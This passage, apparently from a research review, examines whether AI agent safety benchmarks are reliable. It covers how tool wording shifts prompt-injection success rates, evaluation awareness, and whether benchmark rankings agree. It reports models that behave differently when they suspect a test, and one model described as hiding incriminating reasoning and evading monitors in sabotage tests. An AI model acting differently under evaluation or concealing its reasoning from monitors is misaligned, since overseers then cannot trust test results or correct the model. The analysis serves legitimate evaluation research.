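| ASB | Neutral | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.21 | +6.33 to +21.10 |
| MCPTox | Threatening | GPT-5-mini | −11.00 | −15.60 to −6.57 |
| MCPTox | Threatening | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.11 | −7.55 to −0.99 |
| AgentDojo | Threatening | GPT-4o-mini | −0.50 | −3.65 to +2.51 |

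On ASB, neutral names raised the ASR from 36.67% to 48.34% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.85% to 34.06% for Haiku. GPT-5-mini's ASR is 14 to 16 percentage points higher than Haiku's when both are tested with the same names, but the two models would look about equally vulnerable if Haiku were tested with neutral names and GPT-5-mini with the original ones.

In these ASB figures, an attack succeeds only if the agent calls the malicious tool and never refuses. ASB's own rule counts a call to the malicious tool as a success even if the agent also refuses, which happened in 5% to 28% of the successes. Under that rule, neutral names raised the ASR by a similar amount, 14.07 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.05 for Haiku.

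The evidence that models avoid tools that sound dangerous is mixed. The threatening names in MCPTox were also longer than the originals and contained more words, so the researchers tested harmless names of the same length and form. These alone lowered GPT-5-mini's ASR by 8.54 points, most of the 11-point effect, but made almost no difference for Haiku. The researchers added this control after seeing their first results, although they fixed its design before running it.

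ASR can vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. Two sets of MCPTox runs with GPT-5-mini used the same text as the original, but their ASRs were 1.0 and 3.1 points lower. Differences of two or three points in this experiment may therefore be due to chance.

The small effect on AgentDojo doesn't show that the benchmark is unaffected by wording. The researchers tested only one older model there, and they added threatening words to ordinary tools, which differs from the change they made to ASB. The new wording also lowered the agent's success by 5.36 points on harmless tasks that needed the tool. The model seems to have become more reluctant to use the tool for these tasks without becoming clearly safer.

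Real attackers name their own tools and have no reason to call one `DNSPoisoning`, so ASB's original names probably make agents look safer than they would be against a competent attacker. Karamchandani and colleagues recommend testing each attack in several wordings, so that a claim of robustness doesn't rest on a single wording.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave more carefully because it detects signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An alarming tool name could be one such sign, since these names are rare in ordinary work. The ASB result could therefore come from models recognizing the danger, the test, or both.

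Some of the most recent evidence comes from *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark that tests models in chat and in control of a simulated robot rather than with MCP servers. On hazardous tasks where models showed their reasoning, they seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of runs where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they voiced suspicion.

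This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models more careful, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. Suspicion can also make a model less careful. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid as instructed, and did so.

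Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, its effect on the overall rate could be modest. A model that suspected a test in a fifth of its runs would have an overall unsafe rate of

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%,

only three points below its rate without suspicion. The effect would be larger for a model that recognised most tests.

This calculation includes only suspicion that appears in the visible reasoning. *SayDo* found none in Claude Fable 5.2's runs, but it was based on only summaries of that model's reasoning. The GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model resists prompt injection better than its predecessor and attempts fewer harmful actions, but can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and evade monitors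 in sabotage tests. If a model can keep thoughts out of its written reasoning, not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

Training may also raise a model's safety scores without the model recognising a particular test. Karamchandani and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on documents about how safety evaluations work. These models did better on safety benchmarks even when they didn't mention being tested. Publishing a benchmark's methods helps other researchers check it, but may also affect the models later tested on it.

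A model can recognise a test in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines, among other things, whether 37 open models recognise a test as such or merely react to its format. A model might notice a familiar question layout but not that the people in a mailbox are invented, so its score on one test of recognition may not predict its behaviour in another. For tool-using agents, researchers could run the same attack in a mailbox with obvious signs of a test and in a more realistic one. If the ASR is higher in the realistic mailbox, and the agent can do the ordinary task equally well in both, recognition of the test is a likely reason for the difference.

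### Should safety benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the benchmarks (W = 0.10, *p* = 0.94). This appears to contradict the idea that a low ASR comes from general safety, since a model that did well on one benchmark should then usually do well on others. The table gives the rate of unsafe outcomes for five of the models. One score is missing because access to the model was limited.

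| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

InjecAgent contributes little to the comparison, because ten of the twelve models had a 0% attack success rate on the 50 cases used. The AgentDojo results are harder to explain. Both benchmarks test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every AgentDojo case and no InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues conclude that these capable models follow all instructions, including injected ones, and note that the results are consistent across AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel.

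A reversed scale could also explain the pattern. Li and colleagues calculate the AgentDojo attack success rate as one minus a value called "security". If that value already recorded successful attacks, the calculated rate would be 100% for a model that resisted every attack. The error would be the same in every setting, so comparing settings wouldn't reveal it. A rate of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 is also hard to reconcile with its predecessor's result on a Gray Swan benchmark, where a single strong attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases.

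The conclusion depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scale. W is about 0.19 when calculated from the rounded scores of the eleven models with complete results and corrected for ties. The published value is 0.10, and the difference may come from rounding and the treatment of ties. Reversing the AgentDojo scores would raise W to about 0.56, which is moderate agreement. Much of that agreement would be due to Grok 4.20, which would then have the worst score on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the original data, the comparison is weak evidence that safety rankings are unrelated.

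Wang, Han and colleagues provide better evidence of disagreement between benchmarks, since their comparison doesn't depend on AgentDojo. They tested 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. GPT-4.1 nano has the best InjecAgent score (0.94) but is in the lower half on AgentHarm (0.42). Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score but correctly accepts only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. A developer could therefore choose a very different model depending on which score they used.

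Benchmarks that measure different behaviours need not agree. A model can act safely itself and still be bad at judging other agents' actions. Wang, Han and colleagues make the same point, and object only to using one benchmark's score in place of another's.

Disagreement between tests of the same behaviour is more troubling, but the evidence on it is limited. Wang, Han and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to compare with InjecAgent results. They did find that AgentHarm results agreed with those of a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under three kinds of jailbreak. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation was 0.72 for 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The corresponding correlation for InjecAgent was only 0.21. A good AgentHarm score is therefore some evidence that a model will refuse other openly harmful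 requests, but a developer worried about instructions hidden in an invoice needs a separate test for those.
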